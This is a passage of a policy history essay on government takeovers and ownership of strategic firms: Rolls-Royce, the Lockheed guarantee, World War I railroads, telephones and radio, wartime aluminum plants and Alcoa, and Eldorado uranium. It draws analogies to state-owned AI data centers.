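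In February 1971 the government refused to provide the roughly £150 million the engine needed. By September 1973 it had spent £138 million net on the main version of the RB211, according to Hansard (1973), so it paid nearly as much anyway. Receivership saved money because it released the state from the old price and from claims with no clear limit.

### The dispute over the price

The government and the receiver had agreed in March 1971 that the new company would pay a "fair price" for the assets. If they could not settle on one, an independent expert would set a binding price. They did agree to transfer the RB211 itself for £1.

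They could not agree about the rest, partly because it was difficult to value goodwill, the worth of a business beyond its physical property. The Conservative politician Peter Rost argued in the Commons that Rolls-Royce's goodwill included years of research that the old shareholders had paid for. Corfield accepted that goodwill counted, but pointed out that the calculation multiplied a profit forecast by a number of years, so a small error in the forecast would become a large error in the valuation.

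The two sides could not agree on a price by the spring of 1972 and referred the matter to the expert, W. E. Parker. They settled at £87.5 million in June 1973, during the hearings (Hansard, 1973). Parker called the result reasonable and fair to both sides. The settlement came roughly two years after the assets changed hands, compared with more than four years for Conrail. The state lent the new company most of the money to pay the receiver.

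### The American loan guarantee

The engine was useless to Rolls-Royce unless Lockheed survived to buy it. Lockheed was the largest American defense contractor and made the Polaris and Poseidon missiles, but it had tied up some $650 million in unfinished work on the TriStar. According to GAO's *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, a December 1972 audit, Lockheed had borrowed $400 million from 24 banks and was arranging to borrow more when Rolls-Royce failed. The banks then refused to continue without a government guarantee.

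Each government's help depended on the other's. Britain would not pay for the engine unless the United States supported Lockheed, and the banks' new credit agreement required adequate British support for the engine. Lockheed's contract with Rolls-Royce would lapse unless the US government offered guarantees of up to $250 million before August 8, 1971.

The House of Representatives approved the guarantee by 192 to 189, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*. The Senate passed it on August 2 by 49 to 48, as Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress* records. President Nixon signed it on August 9, a day after the deadline in the contract, but the companies went ahead.

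Defense mattered less to this decision than Lockheed's missile business might suggest. In his *Statement About Senate Approval of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971), Nixon mentioned the tens of thousands of jobs at stake before Lockheed's importance as a contractor. GAO concluded from the legislative history that Congress mainly wanted to avoid unemployment, supplier failures and losses on the TriStar. Time reported that even David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, based his lukewarm support on jobs and warned against helping "any company that gets into trouble".

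The United States guaranteed bank loans to Lockheed without taking shares in the company. A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission administered the guarantee. Lockheed needed the consent of the board and the banks to pay cash dividends, merge or enter a major new commercial venture. Its guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and the guarantee ended in October 1977. The government never had to repay the banks, and it earned about $30 million, mostly from fees, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978).

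### Why Rolls-Royce is a mixed case

The British government would almost certainly not have bought a solvent Rolls-Royce. It had relied on the company's engines for years without trying to own it. When an opposition member suggested nationalization shortly before Christmas 1970, Corfield dismissed the idea. Ministers turned to nationalization only when the board called in a receiver.

The British government probably would not have bought a bankrupt Rolls-Royce that had no military business. It left the car and diesel businesses, and the jobs in them, to the market, and its stated policy was to let weak firms fail. Insolvency determined when the government took over the company, but military need was the reason it did so. The American government's recent purchase of a stake in Intel also raises the questions of why the government acted and why it did so at that time.

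The evidence on military need is imperfect, because ministers also spoke of airlines and exports and went on to spend heavily on the RB211, a civil engine. Thorpe cited an estimate that canceling it could eliminate 40,000 jobs. Once the state owned the company, it had commercial and political reasons to save the engine that might not have persuaded it to buy the company.

### Sixteen years of state ownership

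Corfield said that the government did not intend to own Rolls-Royce indefinitely. Under a memorandum reproduced in Hansard (1974), the board was to run the company as far as possible like a private one, without government involvement in daily business. The board needed the government's agreement to enter new fields or sell significant parts of the company, and had to consult ministers before choosing a chairman. Lazonick and Prencipe add that investments above £25 million needed government approval.

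The memorandum described the government as sole shareholder, banker and principal customer. These roles could conflict, since a shareholder wants profit and a customer wants cheap engines. Ministers could also use the company for foreign policy. In 1974 a Labour government made Rolls-Royce cancel contracts to maintain aircraft engines for Chile and refused to compensate the company.

Labour then put Rolls-Royce under a state holding body, the National Enterprise Board. The company's chairman, Sir Kenneth Keith, thought this added a needless layer of bureaucracy, and he quarreled openly with the board. In 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government took the company away from the board, whose members all resigned. Thatcher's ministers wanted to sell Rolls-Royce, but it was losing too much money. It lost £193 million in 1983 and cut its workforce from 62,000 to 41,000 between 1980 and 1984.

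The RB211, the engine that had ruined Rolls-Royce, later helped it recover. Engineers found that they could make it much more powerful without the cost of designing a new engine. Lazonick and Prencipe report that Rolls-Royce's share of the world market for civil engines grew from 5 percent in 1987 to 20 percent in 1990. State money had supported the design until then. The company reportedly received £425 million in aid between 1971 and 1979, and another £437 million to launch engines between 1979 and 1988, of which it repaid £118 million.

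The government sold its shares to the public in May 1987, after two profitable years. The flotation raised £1.36 billion, and an issue of new shares brought £283 million into the company. Comparing the proceeds with the £87.5 million purchase price overstates the government's gain, because it leaves out the later aid and the high inflation of the 1970s.

The state kept a golden share in Rolls-Royce, which let it veto any takeover. Under such an arrangement, private investors supply the capital, receive the profits and bear the losses, while the government can still block an unwelcome buyer. But the government still needs contracts, laws or money to choose the company's products or make it keep a factory open.

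Britain kept its golden share in Rolls-Royce with no end date, whereas the limits Congress placed on Conrail's buyers expired after a few years. Britain also capped foreign ownership of the company at 15 percent. The European Commission challenged the cap, and Britain raised it to 29.5 percent in 1989 and 49.5 percent in 1998.

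## Railroads, telephones and radio in the First World War

Between April 1917 and July 1918 the United States government took over the country's radio stations, railroads, telephones and telegraphs. It took whole industries, strong firms along with weak ones, because the country was at war, whereas Britain bought Rolls-Royce only after the company had failed. The officials in charge of telephones and radio hoped to keep them permanently, but nearly everything was back under private control by March 1920.

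### The railroads

In 1917 the railroads employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the American economy, according to Hanna. They were also in poor condition, with neglected track and stations. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), a history of the telephone takeover, blames years of mismanagement and the Interstate Commerce Commission's tight limits on rates. In March 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave railroad workers an eight-hour day, which added to the companies' costs.

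War traffic then surged toward the Atlantic ports and brought the network close to collapse. A Railway War Board tried to coordinate the companies, but some refused to work with it. A strike was also possible.

A clause in the army's 1916 appropriations act already let the president take over any transportation system in wartime and exclude other traffic from it as far as necessary. President Wilson used this power on December 26, 1917. In a statement that day, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (Wilson, 1917), he called the conflict "a war of resources no less than of men" and said the railroads needed a single authority.

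Wilson's order, printed in *Proclamations, 1917* (Wilson, 1917), took effect at noon on December 28. It covered every railroad in general service, with its terminals, warehouses and sleeping cars, but not city streetcars. Wilson put William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, in charge. The companies' directors and officers were to keep running the trains as usual until McAdoo told them otherwise. His orders overrode those of federal and state regulators.

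The companies kept title to their property, and the government in effect rented it. Each year, each company was to receive about its average net operating income for the three years to June 30, 1917, plus maintenance and depreciation. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would get about $10 million a year, regardless of how its trains performed under government control. Hanna cites the law professor William Ross, who says most railroads thought the terms fair or even generous, because those years had been prosperous despite the industry's chronic financial problems. Many people had expected court challenges, but there were none.

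The railroad takeover followed the strategic-asset route, although the railroads were struggling as well as vital. The government took solvent and insolvent lines alike, whereas Conrail later took over only bankrupt ones. The government needed trains to reach the ports, and would probably have acted even if every line had been making good money. The railroads' financial weakness mattered indirectly, because companies that had neglected their track could not cope with the extra traffic.

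McAdoo's Railroad Administration ran the lines as one network. It cut nonessential passenger trains and ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 steam engines for $380 million, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. To prevent strikes, McAdoo raised wages, extended the eight-hour day to all railroad employees and encouraged collective bargaining. The administration also raised rates by 28 percent, but the railroads still ran at a large deficit.

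These decisions influenced who wanted federal control to continue after the war. The unions backed the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railroads and a board of workers, officials and members of the public would run them. The companies were in no hurry to take their lines back, because the administration had allowed them higher rates than the Interstate Commerce Commission had. Shippers, who paid those rates, wanted the commission back in charge. Business groups and newspapers attacked the Plumb Plan as too expensive, and it failed in Congress. A Senate bill to combine the railroads into one system and outlaw strikes also failed.

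Wilson forced a decision by announcing that he would end federal control on March 1, 1920. Congress then passed the Transportation Act, which guaranteed the railroads a 5.5 percent return for two years and made the most profitable lines subsidize weaker ones. The owners got their railroads back with more protection than they had before the war. Winding up the takeover took years. *Proclamation, December 14, 1925* (Coolidge, 1925) still appointed a director general of railroads, presumably to settle old claims.

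### An old plan for the telephones

The military case for taking over the telephones was weaker, because the network was working. For three days in May 1916, the Navy had successfully used the lines of AT&T, the Bell System's parent company, for all communication between its bases and ships. *Government takeover of all telephone systems* (Purple Motes, 2010) notes that the railroads relied heavily on the telegraph, but argues that neither this nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking over every telephone system.

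Some officials had wanted the government to take over the telephones long before the war. By 1913 the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system. That year the new postmaster general, Albert Burleson, recommended government ownership, and he repeated this in later annual reports. A bill for permanent government operation, introduced in January 1918, died in committee.

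A labor dispute then gave Burleson a better argument. Western Union, the largest telegraph company, was laying off workers who joined the telegraphers' union. The union called a strike for April 1918 but postponed it for arbitration, then called another for July 8 and postponed that one at the labor secretary's request. Burleson told Congress that much of the system faced paralysis and that the government also had to stop spies from using the wires.

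The House committee heard only three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of permanent government ownership. In the debate, Representative Martin Madden noted that Wilson had not explicitly asked for the power, but conceded that no member would refuse him anything he needed to win the war. The bill's supporters then produced a letter from Wilson, and the House voted for the takeover by 222 to 4.

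To get that majority, the sponsors had to promise that the takeover would be temporary. The joint resolution allowed the president to take the wires when he thought it necessary for "national security or defense", and required him to return them once a peace treaty was ratified. Wilson had promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on July 16, 1918, and ordered the takeover six days later, although the union had called off its strike. The government took possession at the end of the month.

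Burleson wanted to take over the telephones in peacetime, but Congress had not let him. Congress later agreed only on grounds of national security, so this was also a strategic-asset case, though there was little evidence of military need.

### Control by contract

The Post Office had nobody who knew how to run a national telephone network, so Burleson ordered all employees of the telephone and telegraph companies to keep doing their jobs and reporting to the same superiors. In December 1918 he handed daily operation to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, later testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

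Under a contract that Burleson approved in October, the government guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes, allowed generously for depreciation and accepted liability for injuries and expenses. As Janson and Yoo put it, AT&T in effect kept its old rate of return while the government took on all the risk.

Burleson was less patient with companies that opposed him. He wanted the Commercial Cable Company to combine its undersea cables with those of its chief rival, Western Union. When Commercial Cable's president, Clarence Mackay, refused, Burleson put Western Union in charge of the cables. Commercial Cable kept resisting, and in March 1919 he removed its officers and directors from any supervisory role. Executives at other companies could keep their positions because they were willing to carry out his plans.

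### Why the Bell System did not resist

AT&T had campaigned hard against government ownership before the war, devoting 34 pages of its annual report for 1913 to the subject. Yet no one from the company testified in 1918, and the reason is uncertain. According to company legend, AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, told Wilson that since he had taken the railroads he might as well take the telephones too. Kingsbury denied that the company had supported the takeover, and said he had tried to get into both committees' hearings but was turned away.

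After the resolution passed, AT&T had little choice, and Vail told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. But government control could also help the company cover its rising costs. AT&T's payroll rose from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. State commissions controlled most telephone rates, so AT&T would have had to seek increases state by state. When Vail worried that he would be unable to raise more capital, Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, replied, "It's your salvation. The government will be able to raise your rates".

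Carlton was right. Within a month Burleson approved a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which AT&T had long wanted. He called the charge a way to save labor and materials in wartime, but after the armistice he reduced it to $3.50 instead of abolishing it. He then raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and approved higher local rates, which together were worth about $50 million. Ten states won injunctions against some of the increases, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the federal government's war power overrode state control of rates.

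Burleson also helped AT&T with mergers. In 1913 the company had settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stop buying its direct competitors, a promise known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Burleson, like Vail, believed the country should have a single telephone system. He ordered competing companies to draw up plans to merge, and approved 34 consolidations.

Janson and Yoo argue that this policy helps explain how AT&T's market share recovered from about half in 1907 to 80 percent in 1934. Thirty-four mergers can account for only a small part of that growth, but Burleson's orders reversed an earlier policy that had been holding the company back.

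### The return of the wires

Most other people were unhappy with the results. Supporters of government ownership had said that it would lower rates, but rates went up. State regulators lost much of their power. Service also got worse, which both the Post Office and the industry blamed on wartime shortages of workers and materials.

Burleson also alienated organized labor, which had backed federal control of the railroads. He maintained that government employees had no right to strike, but telephone workers in much of New England did so in April 1919. Burleson calculated that meeting the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the Bell companies almost $40 million. Like the private executives before it, the government wanted to hold down costs, but it also regarded the unions' strikes as illegitimate. Joseph Hayes, who led an association of Western Union employees, told Congress that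 workers throughout the country strongly favored private control.

In May 1919, AT&T and the independent telephone companies asked for their property back. Representative James Aswell, who had sponsored the takeover, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. Congress repealed the resolution, and the companies regained control at midnight on July 31, 1919. The rates Burleson had set could remain in force for up to four more months, giving the companies time to seek state approval. The Treasury paid about $13 million to cover losses. AT&T received $9 million of this and waived another $4 million.

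AT&T's war work also weakened the case for public ownership. John and Laborie write that its project with the Army Signal Corps improved the reputation of private companies that presented themselves as serving the public.

### The Navy takes over radio

The government took over radio first, because a 1912 law already let the president close or control stations in wartime. Wilson used this power on the day the United States entered the war, in *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917). The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its network and closed the rest. It also made amateurs lower their antennas and seal their equipment.

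Navy leaders had wanted control of radio before the war, partly because they distrusted the largest operator, American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. During the war, American Marconi could not show that US citizens owned more than half its stock, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter in a retired captain's history of Navy communications. In December 1916 the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to provide for buying every commercial station within two years. A House committee was still considering a radio bill introduced by its chairman, Joshua Alexander, when the war interrupted its work.

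Wartime control also let the government get around a patent dispute. Several companies held patents on different parts of the vacuum tube, so no manufacturer could legally make a complete one without the others' agreement. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Daniels's deputy, promised that the government would cover any liability for infringement, so the companies could supply the Navy.

Unlike McAdoo and Burleson, Daniels bought property outright. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the Federal Telegraph Company's stations, according to Wikiwand's *Federal Telegraph Company*, and also acquired the company's patents. It then bought all of American Marconi's shore stations except the four most powerful. The New York Herald (1918) reported that these purchases had increased the number of naval stations from 58 to 111.

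Daniels had not asked Congress to approve the purchases. When Alexander's committee took up a bill for permanent Navy control in December 1918, Representative George Edmonds accused him of spending public money on what the committee had already declined to authorize. The Navy had little support elsewhere. It had offended both the large radio companies and the amateurs, and it was competing with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department for control of radio. The committee shelved the bill in January 1919. Congress banned further purchases, and one member called for Daniels's impeachment. Daniels tried again in July, without success.

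### RCA as an American successor

After the armistice, British Marconi offered General Electric more than $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, and wanted exclusive use of the technology. Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963) recounts how two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, stopped the sale in April 1919 by appealing to the patriotism of General Electric's directors. The company had spent over $1 million developing the alternator and no longer had a buyer, so its representative Owen Young asked the officers what to do with it. They suggested that General Electric set up its own radio company.

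The officers and General Electric drafted a government charter for the new company, in which the Navy promised to ask Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels would not sign before consulting the cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without the charter and bought British Marconi's shares in the American subsidiary. The British directors were reluctant to sell but did so, partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American stations.

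The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was founded in October 1919 and took over American Marconi's business, patents and staff. Only US citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could hold no more than 20 percent of the voting stock. At the company's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings. The government returned the remaining private stations on March 1, 1920.

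The Navy had put international radio under American ownership without buying the company, but it soon found that it could not control RCA. By late 1920 RCA was refusing to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio services, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance. Hooper complained to Young, by then RCA's chairman, and the Navy later protested to RCA's corporate partners. RCA responded by implying that it would sue commercial users. It loosened its terms in 1922, but according to Howeth it did not license other manufacturers fairly until 1927. The abandoned charter was meant to make RCA share its patents freely, and without it Bullard could only argue the government's case.

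### What decided how long control lasted

All three takeovers rested on temporary wartime powers, so officials needed a new law to keep control, and opponents only had to block it. But the takeovers did not end because those powers expired. Wilson returned the railroads about ten months before he expected his authority to expire. Congress ended telephone control by passing another law. The resolution that authorized telephone control was to lapse when a peace treaty was ratified, and the Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

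The government's guaranteed payments made the railroads and AT&T more willing to accept a takeover, but did not give it ownership of their property. A wartime document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* put the physical value of the Bell System at about $1.2 billion and identified the cost of buying the wires as the main public objection to keeping them. The Navy, by contrast, kept the coastal radio stations it had bought. In 1920 Congress let the Navy carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress later extended this permission and made it permanent in 1927.

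Good service was not enough to make government control permanent. The New York Herald described the Navy's radio operation as very satisfactory, but the bill for permanent control still failed. Telephone rate increases affected the case for government control more than service quality did, because they broke the promise of cheaper service.

Political support is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. Federal control of the railroads lasted almost sixteen months after the armistice. The unions favored it, and the owners were in no hurry to end it. Control of the telephones lasted less than nine months, and by the end the owners, unions and state regulators all opposed it. The Navy's radio bill lasted only eight weeks. Republicans, who generally favored private ownership, had just won both houses of Congress, but they were not the only opponents. The committee voted unanimously to shelve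 the bill, even though its chairman was still a Democrat and had introduced the bill himself.

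## Aluminum: government plants beside a private monopoly

In the First World War, the US government took over railroads and telephone lines that were already running. In the Second World War, the country had too few plants to make the aluminum its aircraft needed. Until then, one private firm, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), had made all the country's primary aluminum, which comes from ore instead of scrap.

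The government paid for new aluminum plants, kept title to them, and hired Alcoa to build and run most of them. It never seized Alcoa. A seizure would have given officials control of the existing smelters without producing any more metal. After the war, the government used some of the new plants to set up competitors to Alcoa.

### The shortage of 1941

Making aluminum takes two main steps. A refinery turns the ore, bauxite, into a white powder called alumina, and a smelter passes an electric current through dissolved alumina to release the metal. Each pound of aluminum takes about two pounds of alumina and ten kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox, 1950), a court ruling that reviewed the whole industry.

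Patents protected Alcoa from competition until 1909. After that, its bauxite, power sites and experience made it hard for newcomers to enter the industry, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's study *The Aluminum Industry* (Monthly Review, 1957). In 1937 Alcoa began an expansion that more than doubled its capacity over five years, but military demand grew faster. The government restricted civilian use of aluminum in February 1941. A few months later it decided to build more heavy bombers, and Time reported that everyone concerned had badly underestimated how much aluminum the country would need.

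The first new producer was Reynolds Metals, a foil manufacturer. On a trip to Europe in 1939, its founder had seen Germany rearming, according to the timeline *The War Years*. He mortgaged his plants to borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, and Reynolds began smelting in May 1941. But its two smelters could make only about 80,000 tons a year, and the government needed several times that.

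### The Defense Plant Corporation

Most large companies did not want to pay for war plants themselves. They had had too much capacity for ten years, and they remembered how abruptly the government had canceled its contracts after the First World War (Steinmeyer 1969, *Disposition of Surplus War Property*).

The government first let companies write off a new plant against their taxes over five years. This was worth little to a company that did not expect taxable profits. Officials then promised to repay the cost of a plant in sixty installments, so that the company could borrow against the promise. But bankers counted the loan as debt, which could reduce the credit available for the company's ordinary business.

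In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation created a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for plants, owned them, and leased them to private companies for the length of the emergency. A company's military contracts covered the rent, and the lease often gave it an option to buy the plant after the war. An arrangement in which the state owns a plant and a private firm runs it for a fee or under a lease is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated. The atomic program relied on contractors in a similar way.

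The government approved one program to build aluminum plants in June 1941 and a larger one in February 1942. Together they provided two alumina refineries, nine smelters and many factories for shaping the metal. Alcoa designed, built and operated eight of the smelters, and Olin Industries built the ninth. Alcoa managed 22 government plants in total, according to *The War Years*. American output of primary aluminum rose from less than 164,000 tons in 1939 to more than 920,000 tons in 1943. Monthly Review puts the federal investment at $705 million, while Alcoa spent about $300 million on its own plants.

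By the end of 1944 the government owned 58 percent of the country's smelting capacity, none of it taken from a private owner. But it depended heavily on Alcoa, which operated more than 90 percent of the capacity. According to *Second break-up*, a history of the industry by Hanners (2017), Justice Department official James McGranery later complained to Congress that the country had only "one small pool of experience" to draw on.

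Some critics suspected Alcoa of putting government plants where power or transport would be too expensive for a future competitor. Knox found that nobody had proved this. Hanners cites evidence that the military chose the sites, for reasons such as security and the supply of labor and power.

### Power from federal dams

Aluminum took ten kilowatt-hours a pound to make, so the 1943 output required more than 18 billion kilowatt-hours, or a constant supply of about 2,100 megawatts. Smelters have to run day and night because, if the power fails, the molten material in the pots hardens, and restarting them is difficult and expensive.

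Much of the new power supply came from public dams. The Tennessee Valley Authority sold power to Alcoa in the South, and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency created in 1937, sold power from dams on the Columbia River in the Pacific Northwest. *The War Years* reports that the government appropriated $2 billion during the war to increase the Columbia dams' generating capacity sixfold. That was nearly three times what the government invested in aluminum plants, though the dams also served other users.

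The need for power changed where aluminum was made. The Pacific Northwest had made none before 1939, but it was one of the few regions with electricity to spare, and by 1943 it made 28 percent of the national total. Alcoa also ran two government smelters in California, but they did not keep operating after the war because they could have obtained enough power only through rationing.

### Finding competitors for Alcoa

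While Alcoa was running the government's plants, the government was suing it. The Justice Department had filed an antitrust case in 1937 and asked the courts to dissolve the company. The trial judge ruled for Alcoa. Four Supreme Court justices disqualified themselves from the appeal, so Congress passed a law that let a federal appeals court in New York make the final decision.

That court ruled in March 1945 that Alcoa had illegally monopolized the market for aluminum ingot, the basic metal that factories buy. In his opinion in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Hand (1945) put Alcoa's share at more than 90 percent. The trial judge had calculated 33 percent by counting recycled aluminum as competition and leaving out the ingot that Alcoa turned into its own products. Hand included that ingot because Alcoa's products reduced the demand for ingot, and he excluded recycled aluminum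 because Alcoa had controlled its supply when it first made the metal.

The court did not break up Alcoa. Hand reasoned that nobody could know what the industry would need until the government had disposed of its plants. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 already required officials to dispose of them in a way that discouraged monopoly.

Hanners reports that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation contacted 224 companies seeking buyers for the plants, and nearly all of them declined. One reason was that a smelter needs a secure supply of alumina. The government owned a large alumina refinery at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, but it used low-grade ore and Alcoa held the patents on the process. An early government plan would have sold or leased several plants to Alcoa, but the Justice Department objected and Congress rejected the plan.

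In January 1946 Stuart Symington, the official in charge of disposing of the government's aluminum plants, publicly accused Alcoa of using its patents to obstruct the process. Alcoa's executives came to Washington two days later. They first offered to license the patents if the government dropped its antitrust case, and then if it let Alcoa bid for the plants on equal terms. Officials refused both. Alcoa next proposed a royalty of $1 a ton on most of the refinery's output, and finally gave up the royalty. The company had a strong reason to cooperate, because a court had yet to decide whether to break it up.

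Reynolds leased the Hurricane Creek refinery that April. Kaiser, a construction and shipbuilding group with no experience in aluminum, leased a smelter and a rolling mill near Spokane, Washington, and later a refinery in Louisiana. The terms were generous. In the first year, Kaiser paid $458,000 in rent for the smelter and made a $5.9 million profit, according to Hanners. In 1949 it bought all three plants, which had cost $90 million to build, for $36 million, as Time reported. Reynolds bought four plants for $48.4 million.

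Knox wrote that the program was meant mainly to create competition, and only secondarily to recover the government's money. By 1950 Reynolds and Kaiser had taken over only four of the nine government smelters, or about two-fifths of the nine plants' capacity. The government scrapped the equipment at the largest smelter, in New York.

The effect on the industry was still large:

| Share of US primary aluminum (percent) | Government | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser |
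|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1940 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Smelting capacity by owner, end of 1944 | 58 | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| Output by operator, 1948 | 0 | 52 | 27 | 21 |

### The 1950 ruling

Alcoa asked the trial court in 1947 to declare that the company no longer had a monopoly. The government responded the next year by asking the court to make Alcoa give up some of its plants. In June 1950 Judge John Knox turned down both requests. With imports and recycled metal included, Alcoa had about half the market, and Reynolds and Kaiser together had about 35 percent. Knox did not think these figures proved that Alcoa still had monopoly power, but he was not confident that competition would last.

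He gave several reasons for leaving Alcoa whole. The country needed a strong aluminum industry for its security, and a company made from pieces of Alcoa might soon fail. Alcoa had only one modern alumina refinery, so it could not easily share its supply with a new firm. Splitting its research department would do harm. Few experienced managers worked outside Alcoa, and many of those at Reynolds and Kaiser had trained at Alcoa.

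Knox thought the greater danger came from Aluminium Limited, a low-cost Canadian producer that Alcoa had spun off in 1928. Eleven shareholders held a majority of the stock in both companies, and they could have used the Canadian firm to overwhelm Reynolds and Kaiser. He ordered Alcoa's shareholders to sell their stock in one company or the other. He also struck down terms that made users of Alcoa's patents share their improvements with Alcoa, and kept the case open for another five years. In 1957 another judge refused to extend that period.

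The government turned a monopoly into an industry of three producers without taking over any of them. Owning the plants let it choose who could enter the industry, and at what price. But the new producers also needed cheap public power and Alcoa's patents, and the threat of a breakup helped to get the patents. The industry was still less competitive than the law's sponsors had hoped, since three large companies made all the country's primary aluminum in 1950.

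### Smelters and data centers

The closest equivalent of a smelter in AI is a data center, which is also expensive and uses a lot of electricity. A government could build and own data centers and lease them to several AI developers, including newcomers. It would then have some say over who could train the most capable models, as the US government once had over who could make aluminum.

The comparison with AI is weakest on money. In 1940 companies would not build enough war plants at their own expense, so the country's capacity depended on federal money. Private firms now pay for AI data centers. The whole federal investment in aluminum plants would be somewhat more than $10 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's computing contracts alone are many times larger. A state program of that size would help university researchers or a small developer, but it would not give the government anything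 like 58 percent of the country's AI computing power.

The government's Korean War policy is a better guide to what it might do when companies are willing to build. Cashin (1957) describes how aluminum companies built new smelters with their own money during that war, in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, the ruling that ended the antitrust case. The government let them write off most of the cost over five years, much as it had offered in 1940. The offer worked better this time, presumably because aluminum was selling well and the companies expected taxable profits.

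The government also signed supply contracts. It promised to buy up to five years' output from a new smelter if the company could not sell or use the metal, and to guarantee construction loans under certain conditions. In return, it had the right to buy any or all of that output at market prices. For those five years, the company had to offer independent manufacturers two-thirds of the smelter's production, less whatever the government took. Under a similar contract for a data center, the government might guarantee a loan if the company gave it priority use in an emergency and rented some capacity to smaller developers.

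But a company that does not need the help can refuse the conditions. The copper producer Anaconda, which opened an aluminum smelter in 1955, accepted the tax relief but declined the supply contract because it did not want to be required to sell to independents. Wealthy AI developers could do the same. The Korean War program also did less for competition than the postwar sales had. The three established producers built most of the new capacity because newcomers could no longer buy plants at a fraction of their cost.

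Data centers also lose value faster than smelters. Kaiser and Reynolds could compete in 1949 with plants that were six or seven years old. Advanced AI chips of that age would be far behind the newest ones, so a government that kept its data centers for several years would have much less to offer a new competitor. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

A newcomer needs technology as well as a plant, and the most important difference is that an AI developer's model weights and training methods are mostly secret. In aluminum, the patents on smelting had expired decades earlier, and those on low-grade ore were public documents that Alcoa could license. A new company with a government data center could train its own model or use one with public weights, but to run the leading developer's model it would need that developer's cooperation or an order compelling it.

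A newcomer to AI would also need skilled people. Kaiser made up for its inexperience partly by hiring some of the hundreds of workers Alcoa had let go after the war, but an AI newcomer would have to recruit researchers whom the leading developers are trying hard to keep.

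## Uranium: from private mines to a state monopoly

The American government left Alcoa in private hands during the Second World War and built its own aluminum plants. Governments went much further with uranium. In January 1944 Canada expropriated Eldorado, a private company that owned North America's main uranium refinery. In August 1946 the United States made its government the sole owner of fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

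### How a radium company became strategic

The brothers Gilbert and Charles LaBine founded Eldorado in 1926 to mine gold. Four years later Gilbert found pitchblende, an ore that contains radium and uranium, beside Great Bear Lake in Canada's far north. The company refined the ore at Port Hope, Ontario, and sold the radium for $25,000 a gram, according to Time's *Radium City*, published just after the bombing of Hiroshima. It had little use for the leftover uranium. Eldorado shut its mine in 1940, after a Belgian rival with a mine in the Congo had competed hard for the radium trade and the war had closed European markets.

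American scientists revived Eldorado. An American order for 60 tons of uranium oxide in March 1942 was enough to reopen its mine, according to Robert Bothwell's official history of the company, which Edwards (1998) quotes at length in *Use of Canadian Uranium*. The US Army ordered another 350 tons in July and 500 in December. Eldorado made a profit of $280,000 that year.

### Buying the shares in secret

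In April 1942, C. D. Howe, Canada's munitions minister, was already wondering whether to leave uranium entirely in private hands. On June 15, the British high commissioner brought two scientists to see the prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King. They told him that the first country with an atomic bomb would win the war, and asked Canada to acquire the mining property so that competing buyers would not drive up the price. Howe and his advisers concluded that the government should own the deposit as well as control it. In July, President Roosevelt agreed that the United States should encourage Canada to go ahead.

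A secret cabinet order of July 15 set aside $4.9 million, about $75 million in 2020 money, to buy enough Eldorado shares for effective control, as Wagner reports in *Canada and the Atomic Bomb*. Howe had Gilbert LaBine, the company's president, buy the stock quietly, according to Wikipedia's *Gilbert LaBine*. A public offer would have raised the price and might have led foreign governments to ask why Canada wanted an obscure radium company. The shareholders who sold did not know what the buyer knew, and in peacetime a president who bought them out on those terms for a secret client would probably have faced legal action.

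The purchases did not immediately give Ottawa control of the uranium. Eggleston writes that for a time the government could not find out what LaBine had agreed to sell to the Americans. Yet the military historian C. P. Stacey, whom Wagner quotes, thought that from July 1942 onward LaBine would have carried out any government instruction. Both accounts can be true if nobody in Ottawa gave him clear instructions.

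The problem with this became obvious in 1943, when British and Canadian scientists needed uranium for a laboratory they had set up in Montreal to design a reactor. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist at the laboratory, estimated that American orders would take up Eldorado's planned production until as late as 1946, according to The Walrus (2023). On July 28 Howe ordered LaBine to deliver uranium only on the instructions of the head of Canada's National Research Council. In September the government reserved all new discoveries of radioactive minerals for the state and banned private prospectors from claiming them, according to CIM Magazine's *The rush for Saskatchewan's uranium*.

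### The open expropriation

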